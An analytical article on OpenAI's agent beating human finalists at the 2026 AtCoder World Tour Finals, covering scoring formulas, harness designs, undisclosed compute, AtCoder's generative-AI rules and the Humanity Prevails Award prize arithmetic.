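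If everyone could work during the ten-hour break, it favoured the agent, which could have used all of it. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), which profiles the 12 finalists, lists how long nine of them said they usually sleep. Their answers ranged from six to ten hours and averaged about eight, counting a range such as "6–8 hours" as its midpoint. A finalist who slept for eight hours would have had at most two left for the problem.

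At Sakana AI's rates, that means about six revisions for the person and 250 for the agent. The comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, because later revisions tend to bring smaller gains. Sleep also helps a person think clearly the next day. Ten uninterrupted hours would still have been valuable to a system that could test its own programs.

If nobody was allowed to work, the break would have helped the humans slightly, because AtCoder could hardly have stopped them from thinking about the problem, whereas OpenAI could have shut its agent down completely. A third possibility is that the finalists had to stop while the agent carried on, which would have been the worst arrangement for them. The published rules neither describe this arrangement nor exclude it.

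If the agent's first submission after 08:00 scored much higher than its last one before 22:00, it probably kept working overnight. Similar scores would be less informative, since an agent can run all night without finding a better solution.

### The result and the size of the margin

According to Understanding AI, Dębiak said that OpenAI's agent had "completely demolished human competitors". Unofficial figures posted on X gave the agent about 50 billion points, roughly four times the best human score. Even if these figures are correct, the agent's solution was not necessarily four times as good.

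The ratio depends on the scoring formula, which AtCoder chooses separately for each heuristic problem. The table shows how the delivery van's two routes from earlier, one of 6 kilometres and one of 8, would score under three invented formulas, where L is the length of the route in kilometres.

| Formula | Score for 6 km | Score for 8 km | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 / L | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 10 − L | 4 | 2 | 2 |
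| 2^(10 − L) | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The better route is 25% shorter in every row, but depending on the formula, its score is a third higher, twice as high or four times as high. The last formula doubles the score for each kilometre saved, so a modest improvement in the route raises the score a lot.

Totals from the 2025 and 2026 finals aren't comparable because the two finals had different problems. Dębiak scored about 1.8 trillion points in 2025, 36 times the figure on X for the 2026 agent, but that doesn't show which program was better.

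The choice of formula can also change who wins. Suppose one program finds routes of 6 and 9 kilometres on two maps, and another finds routes of 7 kilometres on both. Under the second formula, the first program scores 4 + 1 = 5 and loses to the other's 3 + 3 = 6. Under the third formula, it scores 16 + 2 = 18 and beats the other's 8 + 8 = 16. This is fair because contestants know the formula while writing their programs, so they can aim for a few excellent answers or for consistently good ones, whichever scores more.

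Dębiak estimated the margin in time rather than with the formula. He told Understanding AI that humans, who had two days, would probably need at least a few more to match the agent's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

Dębiak is well placed to judge, but progress on a heuristic problem is uneven. A contestant may gain almost nothing for a day and then double the score with a new idea, or may never have that idea. Dębiak was also guessing how long people would take to reach a score that none of them had come close to.

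His estimate suggests that the humans would not have caught up even if they had worked through the overnight break. If the agent did run overnight, it is harder to say how much of its lead it would have kept without those ten hours.

### A problem meant to help humans

The Understanding AI reporter stated as fact, without naming a source, that the problem was "designed to help humans succeed." AtCoder did not mention this in the contest rules. The wording also does not make clear whether the organizers created a problem for this purpose or picked the most suitable one from several candidates.

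The most obvious way to help humans would be to choose a problem that doesn't suit simulated annealing. Sakana AI found that its 2025 agent was very good at this method. On one old AtCoder problem, the agent's best solution would have placed fifth in the original contest. The agent struggled when a problem needed a different type of algorithm.

Simulated annealing works well when a small change to an answer has a small effect on its score, because the program can then improve the answer step by step. It works badly when a small change can ruin the answer, because reaching a good solution may then require several changes at once, and the score doesn't show when the program is close. The finalist bowwowforeach enjoys "simulated annealing speed-up battles", but a contest meant to help people against an AI should probably avoid them.

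Organizers could also choose a problem in which one insight is worth more than many small improvements. Dębiak's decision in 2025 to keep the robots in one group was such an insight. Several finalists like this kind of problem, including eijirou, who enjoys those that require "deep and natural observations", and Shun_PI, who likes to reason logically from insights to an approach.

A problem that people can study by eye might also help the human contestants. Sakana AI's agent had trouble designing algorithms by watching how a program behaved. For example, a person looking at a drawing of a delivery route may notice at once that the van keeps crossing its own path, which the total distance alone would not reveal. They can then write a step that removes the crossings.

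The finalist nikaj prefers problems with low variance, where a program's score doesn't change much from one input to the next, because they make testing faster. This could also reduce the advantage of having a lot of computing power. If scores vary by a standard deviation of s, the average over n inputs has a typical error of s / √n. To measure a program's average score to within 0.5%, a contestant needs:

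- 400 test runs if scores vary by 10%, since 10 / √400 = 0.5
- 16 test runs if scores vary by 2%, since 2 / √16 = 0.5

At the 2025 time limit of two seconds a run, the first test takes more than 13 minutes on a single processor and the second takes about half a minute. An entrant with 400 processors could finish either in about two seconds. A person with one computer therefore loses much less time to testing on a low-variance problem.

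All these ideas were based on Sakana AI's early agent, which was out of date by 2026. By the time ALE-Agent won an AtCoder contest, the company was using several leading models together and giving them more computing time, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*. Organizers who planned a problem around the early agent's weaknesses could easily have chosen one that gave the 2026 agent no trouble.

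Choosing a problem that rewards insight could also have failed, because such a problem helps people only if they find the insight within two days. If the agent had found it first, its lead would have grown, since the humans could not have caught up with small improvements.

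## What the agent and the humans could use

Most of the public information about OpenAI's 2026 agent comes from Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who commented on the Algorithm final's livestream. According to The Decoder, he described it as a model with a small harness to scale test-time compute. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, starts its attempts and chooses what to submit. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a problem. Minaiev also said that the agent had no internet access and that its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week.

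"Comparable" could mean GPT-5.6 itself, an experimental version of it, or another model that was about as good. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result with a public model. OpenAI still disclosed more than it did in 2025, when it did not name its model.

The word "small" presumably describes the software. A small harness can still use an enormous amount of computing power, because a few lines of code can start a thousand attempts.

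Minaiev was talking about the Algorithm final. OpenAI may have used the same agent in the Heuristic final, but his description may not apply there because that final had a different kind of problem and lasted two days.

Without internet access, the agent could not look up old problems or published algorithms. This was probably less of a handicap for the agent than it would be for a person, because a model learns a lot of such material in training. The agent may still have run on a server outside the contest hall, since a model can receive a problem and send back a program without being able to open web pages.

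The Decoder's report does not mention whether the agent could run its own programs. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's models could compile and test code in a sandbox (a closed environment) but had no internet access, according to the OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky, quoted in Willison (2025). The AtCoder agent very likely had something similar.

### How a harness can work

Minaiev's reported remarks don't explain what the AtCoder harness did. What follows is a general explanation, based on other systems for programming contests.

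The simplest use of a harness is to let the model try again. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a correct program, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds 99% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model that misreads a problem often misreads it the same way again. If the chance is zero, extra attempts don't help.

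The harness then has to find the one good program among hundreds of bad ones. For an Algorithm problem, it can have the model write a second program that is slow but easy to get right, then compare its answers with each candidate's on thousands of small inputs. In the earlier example of counting pairs that add up to 10, the slow program would try every pair in lists of five or six numbers. If a candidate gives a different answer, at least one of the programs has a bug. The harness also needs to test very long lists, since a program can be correct on every short list and still exceed the time limit.

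OpenAI used a harness of this kind at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. sberens, a user of the programming website Codeforces, quoted the company's description of it. For each problem, the system generated many candidate programs and submitted 50. It chose those 50 using their results on the public tests, their results on tests written by the model, and a score from a separately trained function. It earned 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile.

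Some harnesses also revise programs after seeing the judge's verdict. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, described one that they built at the chipmaker NVIDIA and named GenCorrect. It works in up to five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs for the problem.
2. The harness discards the invalid ones and picks 10 that differ from one another.
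3. It submits those 10 to the judge.
4. The model gets the results, along with three of the earlier programs, and writes a new set of candidates.

The second step matters because most of the 200 programs may share the same idea, and submitting ten versions of a wrong idea wastes nine submissions. GenCorrect therefore keeps a set C of chosen programs and adds the candidate c that is least like any of them:

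next choice = the c with the largest value of min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)]

Here sim(c, z) measures the similarity of two programs. Suppose the harness has already chosen P and R. Candidate S has a similarity of 0.4 to P and 0.8 to R, so its distance from the nearest chosen program is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Candidate T has a similarity of 0.5 to both, so its distance is 0.5, and the harness chooses T because it is farther away. After choosing up to ten programs this way, the harness groups every other candidate with the chosen program it most resembles and submits the most promising program from each group.

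All this can greatly change a result even when the model stays the same. The 2025 olympiad had a maximum score of 600 points, and a gold medal required 438.3. On its problems, Ficek and colleagues' larger model averaged 304 points with a single attempt at each problem, 343.9 after one round of GenCorrect, and 502 after five. Another NVIDIA model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reached 439 points on the same problems within 2,000 generated programs and 508 within 5,000. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a third system's performance rose consistently with the available computing power.

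The olympiad gives partial credit, however, so a harness can use the score to judge how close each program came. AtCoder's Algorithm division gives none, so the ICPC is a closer comparison. Ficek and colleagues' larger model solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals after one round and 9.6 after two, and the next three rounds added nothing. They suggested that a pass or fail result gives the model too little information for further revision. If the same is true at AtCoder, OpenAI's agent needed a model that could find the ideas for problems D and E, as well as computing power.

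Choosing among versions of a program is easier in the Heuristic division because the harness can generate its own inputs and score every version on them. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent writes several programs at once, summarizes what worked, and uses the summary to write the next ones.

A harness can also combine different models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used several models at the 2025 ICPC finals. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. Minaiev spoke of one model at AtCoder, which suggests a simpler setup.

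### What AtCoder and OpenAI left open

AtCoder's pages for the Heuristic and Algorithm finals list no limit on the agent's resources. Neither those pages nor Minaiev's reported remarks answer the following questions.

- How much computing did the agent use? It might have run on a few processors or on thousands.
- How many copies of the model worked at once? A hundred copies would get through 700 hours of work in a seven-hour final. AtCoder made the Heuristic final an individual competition, but did not define an individual for an entrant that can be copied.
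- What did it cost? A rough figure would show whether a small company could afford the same performance, or only a large laboratory.
- Did anyone at OpenAI intervene? Restarting a crashed program would be harmless, while telling the agent to abandon a bad idea could decide a problem. The two-day Heuristic final, with its overnight break, gave staff much more time to do either.
- How did the problems reach the agent? A program could have fetched the text, or a person could have pasted it in. Either is fine if the agent got the same statement as the finalists at the same moment.

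AtCoder has rules on the last question for its ordinary algorithm contests. Contestants may have an AI translate the problem statement, using a prompt that AtCoder supplies, but may not have it write a summary. A good summary can do part of the contestant's work by leaving out the story around a problem and keeping the mathematics.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 model competed without human help. The company had good reason to do the same in 2026, because a win with human help would have proved much less. Minaiev's appearance on the livestream while E was still unsolved shows that OpenAI's staff were following the agent's progress, but it is not evidence that they influenced it.

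Computing and cost have no such precedent, because OpenAI did not publish them in 2025 either.

### The "identical hardware" of 2025

The closest thing to a public statement about hardware is heise online's report that everyone in the 2025 match used identical machines. The Decoder wrote more cautiously that the contestants competed under the same rules and, a year later, that they competed under the same conditions.

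Three kinds of machine take part in such a match, and the claim can't be true of all of them.

AtCoder's judging server was certainly the same for everyone, including its limit on how long a submitted program could run.

A contestant's workstation is the computer on which they write and test code. AtCoder may well have given the finalists identical machines, as organizers of on-site contests often do. It could also have given OpenAI's model one of these machines to compile and test its programs on. That would have been a meaningful restriction, because it would have slowed the model's testing. If the reports meant this, the claim is plausible.

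The servers that run the model itself are almost certainly outside it. OpenAI has not published the size of its 2025 model, but for comparison, NVIDIA's larger contest model has 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At four bits each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of one of the data-center processors that NVIDIA trained it on and is several times what an ordinary desktop computer has. Giving every human finalist the same servers would also have been pointless, because they had no model to run.

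OpenAI has used similar language before. In the passage that sberens quoted, the company wrote that its 2024 olympiad system had competed "under the same conditions as the human contestants", and listed ten hours, six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidates for each problem and picked the best, which no contestant had the means to do. "The same conditions" there meant the time and submission rules, and the phrase probably meant much the same in 2025.

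Neither AtCoder's match rules nor The Decoder's report states that the agent and the finalists had identical hardware in 2026. It is unknown whether the agent tested its programs on a workstation like the finalists' or on a large cluster.

### Could the finalists use AI?

AtCoder's two match pages contain no rule on whether the human finalists could use AI. The Heuristic page links to further rules but doesn't specify which AI policy applied. AtCoder did specify this on another page in 2026, for the final of its team championship, where it named the exact version of its AI rules that teams had to follow.

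AtCoder had very different AI rules for its heuristic and algorithm contests at the time. AtCoder's pages do not establish that each set applied to the matching division of the finals.

Under its heuristic rules, AtCoder (2025) let contestants ask an AI for ideas, have it explain an unfamiliar algorithm or fix a bug, or describe a program in ordinary language and have the AI write it. It prohibited automatically generating many candidates and selecting among them, for example with a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the results.

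A contestant could use Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, to carry out a task in many steps, but broke the rules if the agent ran test cases by itself and chose among several versions. Contestants could also resend a prompt by hand after getting a faulty program. They could use Optuna, a tool that adjusts a program's settings automatically, because it doesn't use generative AI and only explores a strategy that a person has designed.

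AtCoder said mass generation could be extremely powerful in short contests, where people have little time for trial and error. It feared a "pay-to-win" structure in which money or computing power influenced the results. It also described its heuristic contests as competitions between humans.

OpenAI's agent would have broken these rules if it worked anything like the harnesses described above, so AtCoder must have exempted the AI side for the exhibition, whatever rules applied to the humans. AtCoder had made such an exception before, when it gave Sakana AI special permission to enter an agent in ordinary heuristic contests.

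The algorithm rules were much stricter. AtCoder (2025) prohibited all generative AI during a contest except for translating the problem statement. Contestants could not use it to diagnose a bug or convert their code between programming languages, and they had to switch off AI code completion, which suggests code as they type.

Contestants could still use code that an AI had written before the contest. They could also search the internet, if they avoided AI-generated answers, and use Mathematica, a program for mathematics, or the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The encyclopedia helps when a contestant can solve small cases by brute force but can't see the pattern. For example, someone who gets 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 can look them up, learn that they are the Catalan numbers, and find a formula for the rest. If the finalists could look up sequences, they had a resource the agent lacked.

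The strict version was less than a year old. In October 2025, AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban to the AtCoder Grand Contests (AGC) to preserve "the joy of thinking through solutions". The organizers had previously allowed AI in Grand Contests because they expected to set problems that AI could not solve alone. That expectation proved wrong in AtCoder Grand Contest 073, when an AI that was apparently available only to people with a paid plan solved problem C.

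### Which rules probably applied

The algorithm rules list the contests they cover, and the World Tour Finals are not among them, so read literally, the rules did not apply to the final. Even so, the human finalists in the Algorithm division were most likely banned from using AI. AtCoder had just decided that AI spoiled its Grand Contests, and it would be odd to let people who had qualified through those contests use it in the final, especially in a match titled "Human vs. AI".

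The Heuristic division is harder to judge. AtCoder wrote in *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) that its rules would cover all heuristic contests, short or long, from AtCoder Heuristic Contest 049 onward. This could include the final, or it could mean only the numbered series. AtCoder named the rules on the page for the team championship, which was also outside the series, and this suggests that it did not think they applied automatically to every heuristic contest.

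If the permissive rules applied, the finalists could have asked a chatbot for ideas and had it write much of their code. They would then have been people with some AI help competing against an AI that could make as many attempts as OpenAI liked. Losing by a wide margin with that help would be a worse defeat than losing without it. If AtCoder banned AI, part of the gap may have come from the finalists working without tools that many programmers use every day. A finalist could confirm which rules applied by describing the tools they used.

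### The August 2026 ban

In August 2026, AtCoder prohibited generative AI in its short heuristic contests. The old rules had distinguished between asking a chatbot for help and running an automated loop. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explained that this distinction was becoming unclear. Given an ordinary prompt, some chat services might now improve a program, run the test cases, and improve it again without being asked to. Contestants could break the old rules without knowing it, because they can't easily tell what a chat service does internally.

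For that reason, AtCoder first planned to allow such services in long contests. On 30 July it withdrew the plan, announced a survey, and said it was considering two divisions instead.

AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gave the final decision on short contests, which took effect on 29 August, about seven weeks after the World Tour Finals. AtCoder had two main reasons. AI could now develop ideas, write code and improve it from the problem statement alone, so a contestant's own reasoning counted for less. More expensive subscriptions might also give an advantage to people who could pay for them, by providing better models, longer reasoning and more attempts.

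Despite the ban, contestants can use set prompts to translate the problem statement and the tools that AtCoder supplies. They can also use approved code completion from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains. AtCoder kept code completion because heuristic programs tend to be long and because these features respond immediately, without spending time reasoning about the problem.

For long contests, AtCoder plans a Human Only Division, with no generative AI, and a With AI Division, where it expects everyone to use generative AI. It has not set a date because its contest system needs changes first.

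AtCoder did not mention the match in either notice, and the reasons it gave were about the tools and budgets of ordinary contestants. The result may have influenced the decision, since an AI had just beaten 12 of AtCoder's best heuristic programmers. But AtCoder had been tightening its AI rules since 2025, and the way chat services behave would have forced a change anyway.

### What Sakana AI and NVIDIA disclosed

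Two other companies published much more about the resources behind their contest results. Sakana AI spent about $1,300 to win the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 in December 2025 with ALE-Agent. Roughly $1,000 of that went on access to other companies' models and the rest on infrastructure such as rented servers. During the contest, the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 calls a minute in total, at around 21 cents each.

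Sakana AI also published logs of the agent's work, which let outsiders study how it won. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the logs, he still thought people reasoned more accurately, but he thought the agent's combination of reasoning and a huge number of trials gave it an advantage humans do not have.

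The runner-up was yosupo, who later qualified for the 2026 Heuristic final. The agent therefore beat at least one finalist-level opponent, but it didn't always perform that well. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 from the agent's results across several contests. That rating would rank 66th among active users and is well below the rating of every human in the 2026 Heuristic final.

Ficek and colleagues tested NVIDIA's system during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. The system had two five-hour sessions. It could run code but not access the internet, and it was allowed 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 data center processors. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

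The system generated 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, which makes 1,800 per problem and 10,800 across all six. A version of the model had averaged about 84,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt on the 2025 problems. At that average, the whole run would have come to roughly 900 million tokens.

The disclosure also shows how much luck was involved. Ficek and colleagues later ran their standard version five times on the same problems, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have been just below the best human's. OpenAI's agent played each AtCoder final once, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it would solve problem E within seven hours.

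Unlike with OpenAI's result, outsiders have to trust that NVIDIA followed the rules, because the olympiad did not supervise NVIDIA's run or include it in the official rankings.

| | OpenAI, 2026 World Tour Finals | Sakana AI, Contest 058 | NVIDIA, 2026 olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Comparable to" GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | 4,773 model calls | 1,800 programs per problem |
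| Computing or cost | Not stated | About $1,300 | Up to 760 processors |
| Part of the organizer's event | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for saying little about how much computing it used, since that information can help rivals estimate a model's efficiency. Sakana AI had less to hide because it was using other companies' models. But NVIDIA gave figures for its own model.

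### Equal time without equal computing

The agent and the finalists had the same number of hours, the same problems and the same judge. Whether that made the match fair depends partly on what "equal computing" could mean between a person and a machine. There is no obvious way to compare a brain with a processor, and the result depends on the measure. A person uses far less electricity than a data center, but the two are closer in monetary cost. Sakana AI's winning run cost about $325 an hour, within the range a highly specialized consultant might charge.

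Contests have never tried to equalize the advantages people bring with them either. Some finalists have practised for much longer than others, and AtCoder does not handicap them for it. It sets a deadline, judges the submissions and ranks the results. On this view, OpenAI's processors are part of its entrant, just as years of practice are part of a human entrant.

Computing power alone isn't enough to win either. OpenAI presumably had plenty of it in 2025, and its model still lost to Dębiak. Minaiev also said that the company could not have solved most of the 2026 Algorithm problems six months earlier. It is hard to believe that OpenAI was short of processors in January, so its model or harness has probably improved since then.

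The case against this arrangement comes largely from AtCoder's own rules. The company had prohibited mass generation in heuristic contests because it saw the practice as a step toward "pay-to-win", yet it held an exhibition in which one entrant could use money and computing power without a published limit. If mass generation is unfair when a contestant pays to do it with a script, it is hard to see why it becomes fair on a larger scale.

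One reply is that the ban protects competition between people, while the exhibition was meant to find out what an AI can do. A cap on computing power would have limited what it could show. This is reasonable, but the lack of a cap changes what the match compares. If the agent ran many copies of itself at once, each finalist was in effect facing a team, and AtCoder did not let the finalists form teams.

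The NVIDIA results show how much this can matter, since GenCorrect raised the same model's score from far below the gold-medal threshold to far above it. A spectator who saw only the higher score could easily credit the model alone. Ficek and colleagues described their result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, and denied that it was an "equal-resource comparison" with the human contestants.

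It is sensible to treat the AtCoder match the same way. Equal time was a fair rule for deciding whether OpenAI's system could beat the finalists by the deadline, but a poor basis for comparing the model with a single programmer or judging how efficiently either works. The lack of figures on computing power is a bigger problem than the lack of a cap on it, because without the figures outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed and how much the computing power did.

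A future match could address this without severely weakening the AI. AtCoder is considering an official AI service for its contests, with a fixed credit limit for each participant, and it could similarly give an AI entrant a published budget. OpenAI could also rerun the agent on the 2026 problems, once with a tenth of the computing and once with a hundredth. If the smaller runs still solved D and E, most of the objection would disappear.

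## Prizes and the Humanity Prevails Award

In the 2026 finals, AtCoder offered 1,000,000 yen for first place in each division, 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. The Humanity Prevails Award would have added 600,000 yen for a human winner who also beat OpenAI's agent. The two divisions also had equal prizes in 2025.

| Prize in each division | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen |
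| Second place | 200,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Third place | 100,000 yen | 100,000 yen |
| Humanity Prevails Award | None | 600,000 yen |
| Maximum total | 800,000 yen | 2,000,000 yen |

AtCoder doubled first prize, raised second prize by half and kept third prize the same. The Humanity Prevails Award was worth more than second and third prize combined. A human champion who beat the agent would have taken 80% of the division's prize money, compared with 62.5% for the winner in 2025.

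Przemysław Dębiak's 2025 Heuristic win carried a prize of 500,000 yen, and AtCoder listed no extra prize for finishing ahead of OpenAI's model. Under the 2026 prize table, the same result would have earned him 1,600,000 yen.

AtCoder did not specify on the contest pages who funded the award. If the money came from OpenAI's sponsorship, the company was funding a prize for defeating it.

### The two conditions

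AtCoder offered the award to "the participant who defeats the AI and achieves first place". A finalist who outscored the AI but finished second to another human would have received only the ordinary second-place prize.

In practice, "the participant" had to be one of the division's 12 finalists, because AtCoder allowed only on-site participation. Someone who outscored the agent from home in the open contest could not have claimed the money.

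AtCoder did not specify whether "first place" meant first among the humans or first in a table that included the agent. Because the award also requires the winner to beat the agent, both readings give the same result. The award goes to the best human if that person finishes ahead of the agent, and to nobody otherwise.

An exact tie is the one exception. In the Algorithm division, a human with the same points as the agent and a lower penalty would rank higher, which presumably counts as defeating it. If the penalties were equal too, AtCoder would have had to decide what "defeats" meant. A tie was very unlikely in the Heuristic division because scores there run into the billions.

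The condition was kinder to the humans than a series of one-on-one matches would have been, because the agent had to beat the best of 12 people on the day. Suppose each finalist had only a 5% chance of outscoring it, and these chances were independent. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%

The real chance would be lower because the finalists' results aren't independent. When one strong programmer fails to solve a problem, the others often fail too, as happened with problems C and E in the Algorithm final.

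The award gave the finalists no shared interest in a human victory. A finalist in second place stood to lose 1,300,000 yen to the person in first if both were ahead of the agent. If AtCoder had instead promised to split the 600,000 yen among all 12 finalists whenever any of them beat the agent, each would have received 50,000 yen, and even a finalist with no hope of winning would have had a reason to cheer for the leader.

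### Could the agent take a prize from a human?

Whether the agent counted in the prize ranking affects the ordinary prizes far more than it affects the award. The table shows, in yen, what the top three humans would receive in each case.

| Agent's finish | Prizes if AtCoder left the agent out | Prizes if the agent held a place |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth or lower | 1,600,000; 300,000; 100,000 | 1,600,000; 300,000; 100,000 |
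| Third | 1,600,000; 300,000; 100,000 | 1,600,000; 300,000; 0 |
| Second | 1,600,000; 300,000; 100,000 | 1,600,000; 100,000; 0 |
| First | 1,000,000; 300,000; 100,000 | 300,000; 100,000; 0 |

The last row applied in 2026. If the agent held a place, its win cost the best human 700,000 yen in ordinary prize money as well as the award.

AtCoder's two match pages don't make clear whether the result counts toward the championship. They call the match an exhibition, which normally means it doesn't count, but they also say it is held "as part of this contest".

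The best evidence comes from 2025, when AtCoder also called the match a special exhibition. AtCoder's 2026 finalist profiles list terry_u16 as the 2025 runner-up, although OpenAI's model scored higher. AtCoder therefore probably paid terry_u16 the second-place prize of 200,000 yen.

The award's wording also slightly suggests that the ranking includes only humans. If the agent could take first place, the condition "defeats the AI" would be redundant, because a human who came first would already have beaten it. However, organizers do add redundant conditions for emphasis, especially when promoting a match.

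AtCoder's description of the championship also fits this reading. It announced the 2026 finals as an event to "crown the world champion of AtCoder players" and chose the finalists by their results in its 2025 contests. OpenAI's agent did not qualify that way. But the announcement did not mention an AI match, so AtCoder may not have had one in mind.

The Decoder put OpenAI first in the Algorithm final and called tour1st the runner-up, as a reporter covering a match between an AI and humans naturally would. This ranking doesn't show that OpenAI's result changed tour1st's official place. AtCoder also published a combined table in 2025, without moving terry_u16 down to third in the official standings.

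The evidence makes it very likely that AtCoder left the agent out and that the best human in each division won 1,000,000 yen, although AtCoder did not state this on the prize page.

### What the ranking meant for taking risks

The finalists needed to know this before the contest because it affected which risks were worth taking. For example, a Heuristic finalist might lead the other humans but be slightly behind the agent, with time for one more submission. A risky change to the program has a probability p of putting the finalist ahead of the agent. If it fails, two other humans overtake the finalist, because only the last submission counts.

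If the agent is outside the prize ranking, the finalist already has 1,000,000 yen in hand. The gamble pays 1,600,000 if it works and 100,000 if it fails, so it raises the expected prize only if:

1,600,000p + 100,000(1 − p) > 1,000,000, which gives p > 0.6

If the agent holds a place, the finalist is in second with 300,000 yen, and a failure would mean fourth place and no money. The gamble is then worthwhile if:

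1,600,000p > 300,000, which gives p > 0.19

So a finalist with a 40% chance of passing the agent should take the risk if the agent counts for prizes and play safe if it doesn't. Assuming AtCoder did leave the agent out, the award encouraged only fairly safe gambles. Without the award, the leading human finalist would have had no financial reason to try to pass the agent.

The finalists probably cared about the title as well as the money, and nikaj's stated aim was to stop the AI from winning. A finalist who cared enough about that might have gambled at much worse odds.

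### One award or two

AtCoder listed the Humanity Prevails Award in identical words on both contest pages. This could mean that each division has its own award or that both pages refer to the same one.

It is much more likely that each division had its own award than that the two shared one. Each page describes the match as part of "this contest", so "first place" must refer to that contest's own ranking. With a single award, AtCoder would also have needed a rule for what happened if humans won both divisions, such as splitting the money, and neither page has one. The Decoder wrote of "a" Humanity Prevails Award, but its article was mainly about the Algorithm final.

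AtCoder therefore stood to pay up to 1,200,000 yen for two human victories, and up to 4,000,000 yen in prizes overall. No one could have collected both awards, because none of the 24 finalists was in both divisions.

### The outcome

OpenAI's agent finished ahead of every human in both divisions, so no one met the conditions for either award. The agent was not part of the prize ranking, and the remaining prizes came to 1,400,000 yen per division, or 2,800,000 yen in total. This was still 75% more than the 1,600,000 yen offered across the two divisions in 2025. AtCoder's contest pages include no rule for giving unclaimed award money to the runners-up or carrying it over to another year.

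In the Algorithm final, the award stayed open until late in the contest. When the agent had solved four problems for 5,800 points, a human could still have passed it by solving A, D and E for 5,900, but no human solved E. Once the agent had solved all five problems, a finalist could win the award only by also solving all five, with a lower penalty.

A human who led the agent when the Heuristic final ended could still have missed the award, because the system test could have reversed their order. Dębiak was leading at the end of the 2025 final and announced his victory before AtCoder had confirmed it. In 2026, the agent's large lead left little doubt about the result before the system test.

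Understanding AI reported that the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the award ceremony, one for its performance in each division. AtCoder had not listed these among the prizes, so they were probably more a joke at the humans' expense than a payment to the sponsor. They also support the view that AtCoder treated the divisions as two separate matches, and they let the organizers honour the agent without giving it a finalist's prize. At least one finalist might have enjoyed the joke, as yosupo was asked before the finals to name a competitive programmer worth respecting and answered that ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service, "was added to the list".

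The name of the Humanity Prevails Award closely resembles Dębiak's remark after the 2025 final, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)", which PC Gamer quoted in a headline. AtCoder had no award of that name before his remark. The organizers probably borrowed the phrase from him, but AtCoder did not explain the name on either contest page.

The agent won both divisions. The best human in the Algorithm division, tour1st, was due 1,000,000 yen under the likely reading of the rules, or 300,000 yen if the agent counted in the placings. The best human in the Heuristic division was due the same amount, since the prize table was the same. AtCoder's page for the Heuristic final lists the prizes but doesn't name the people who won them.
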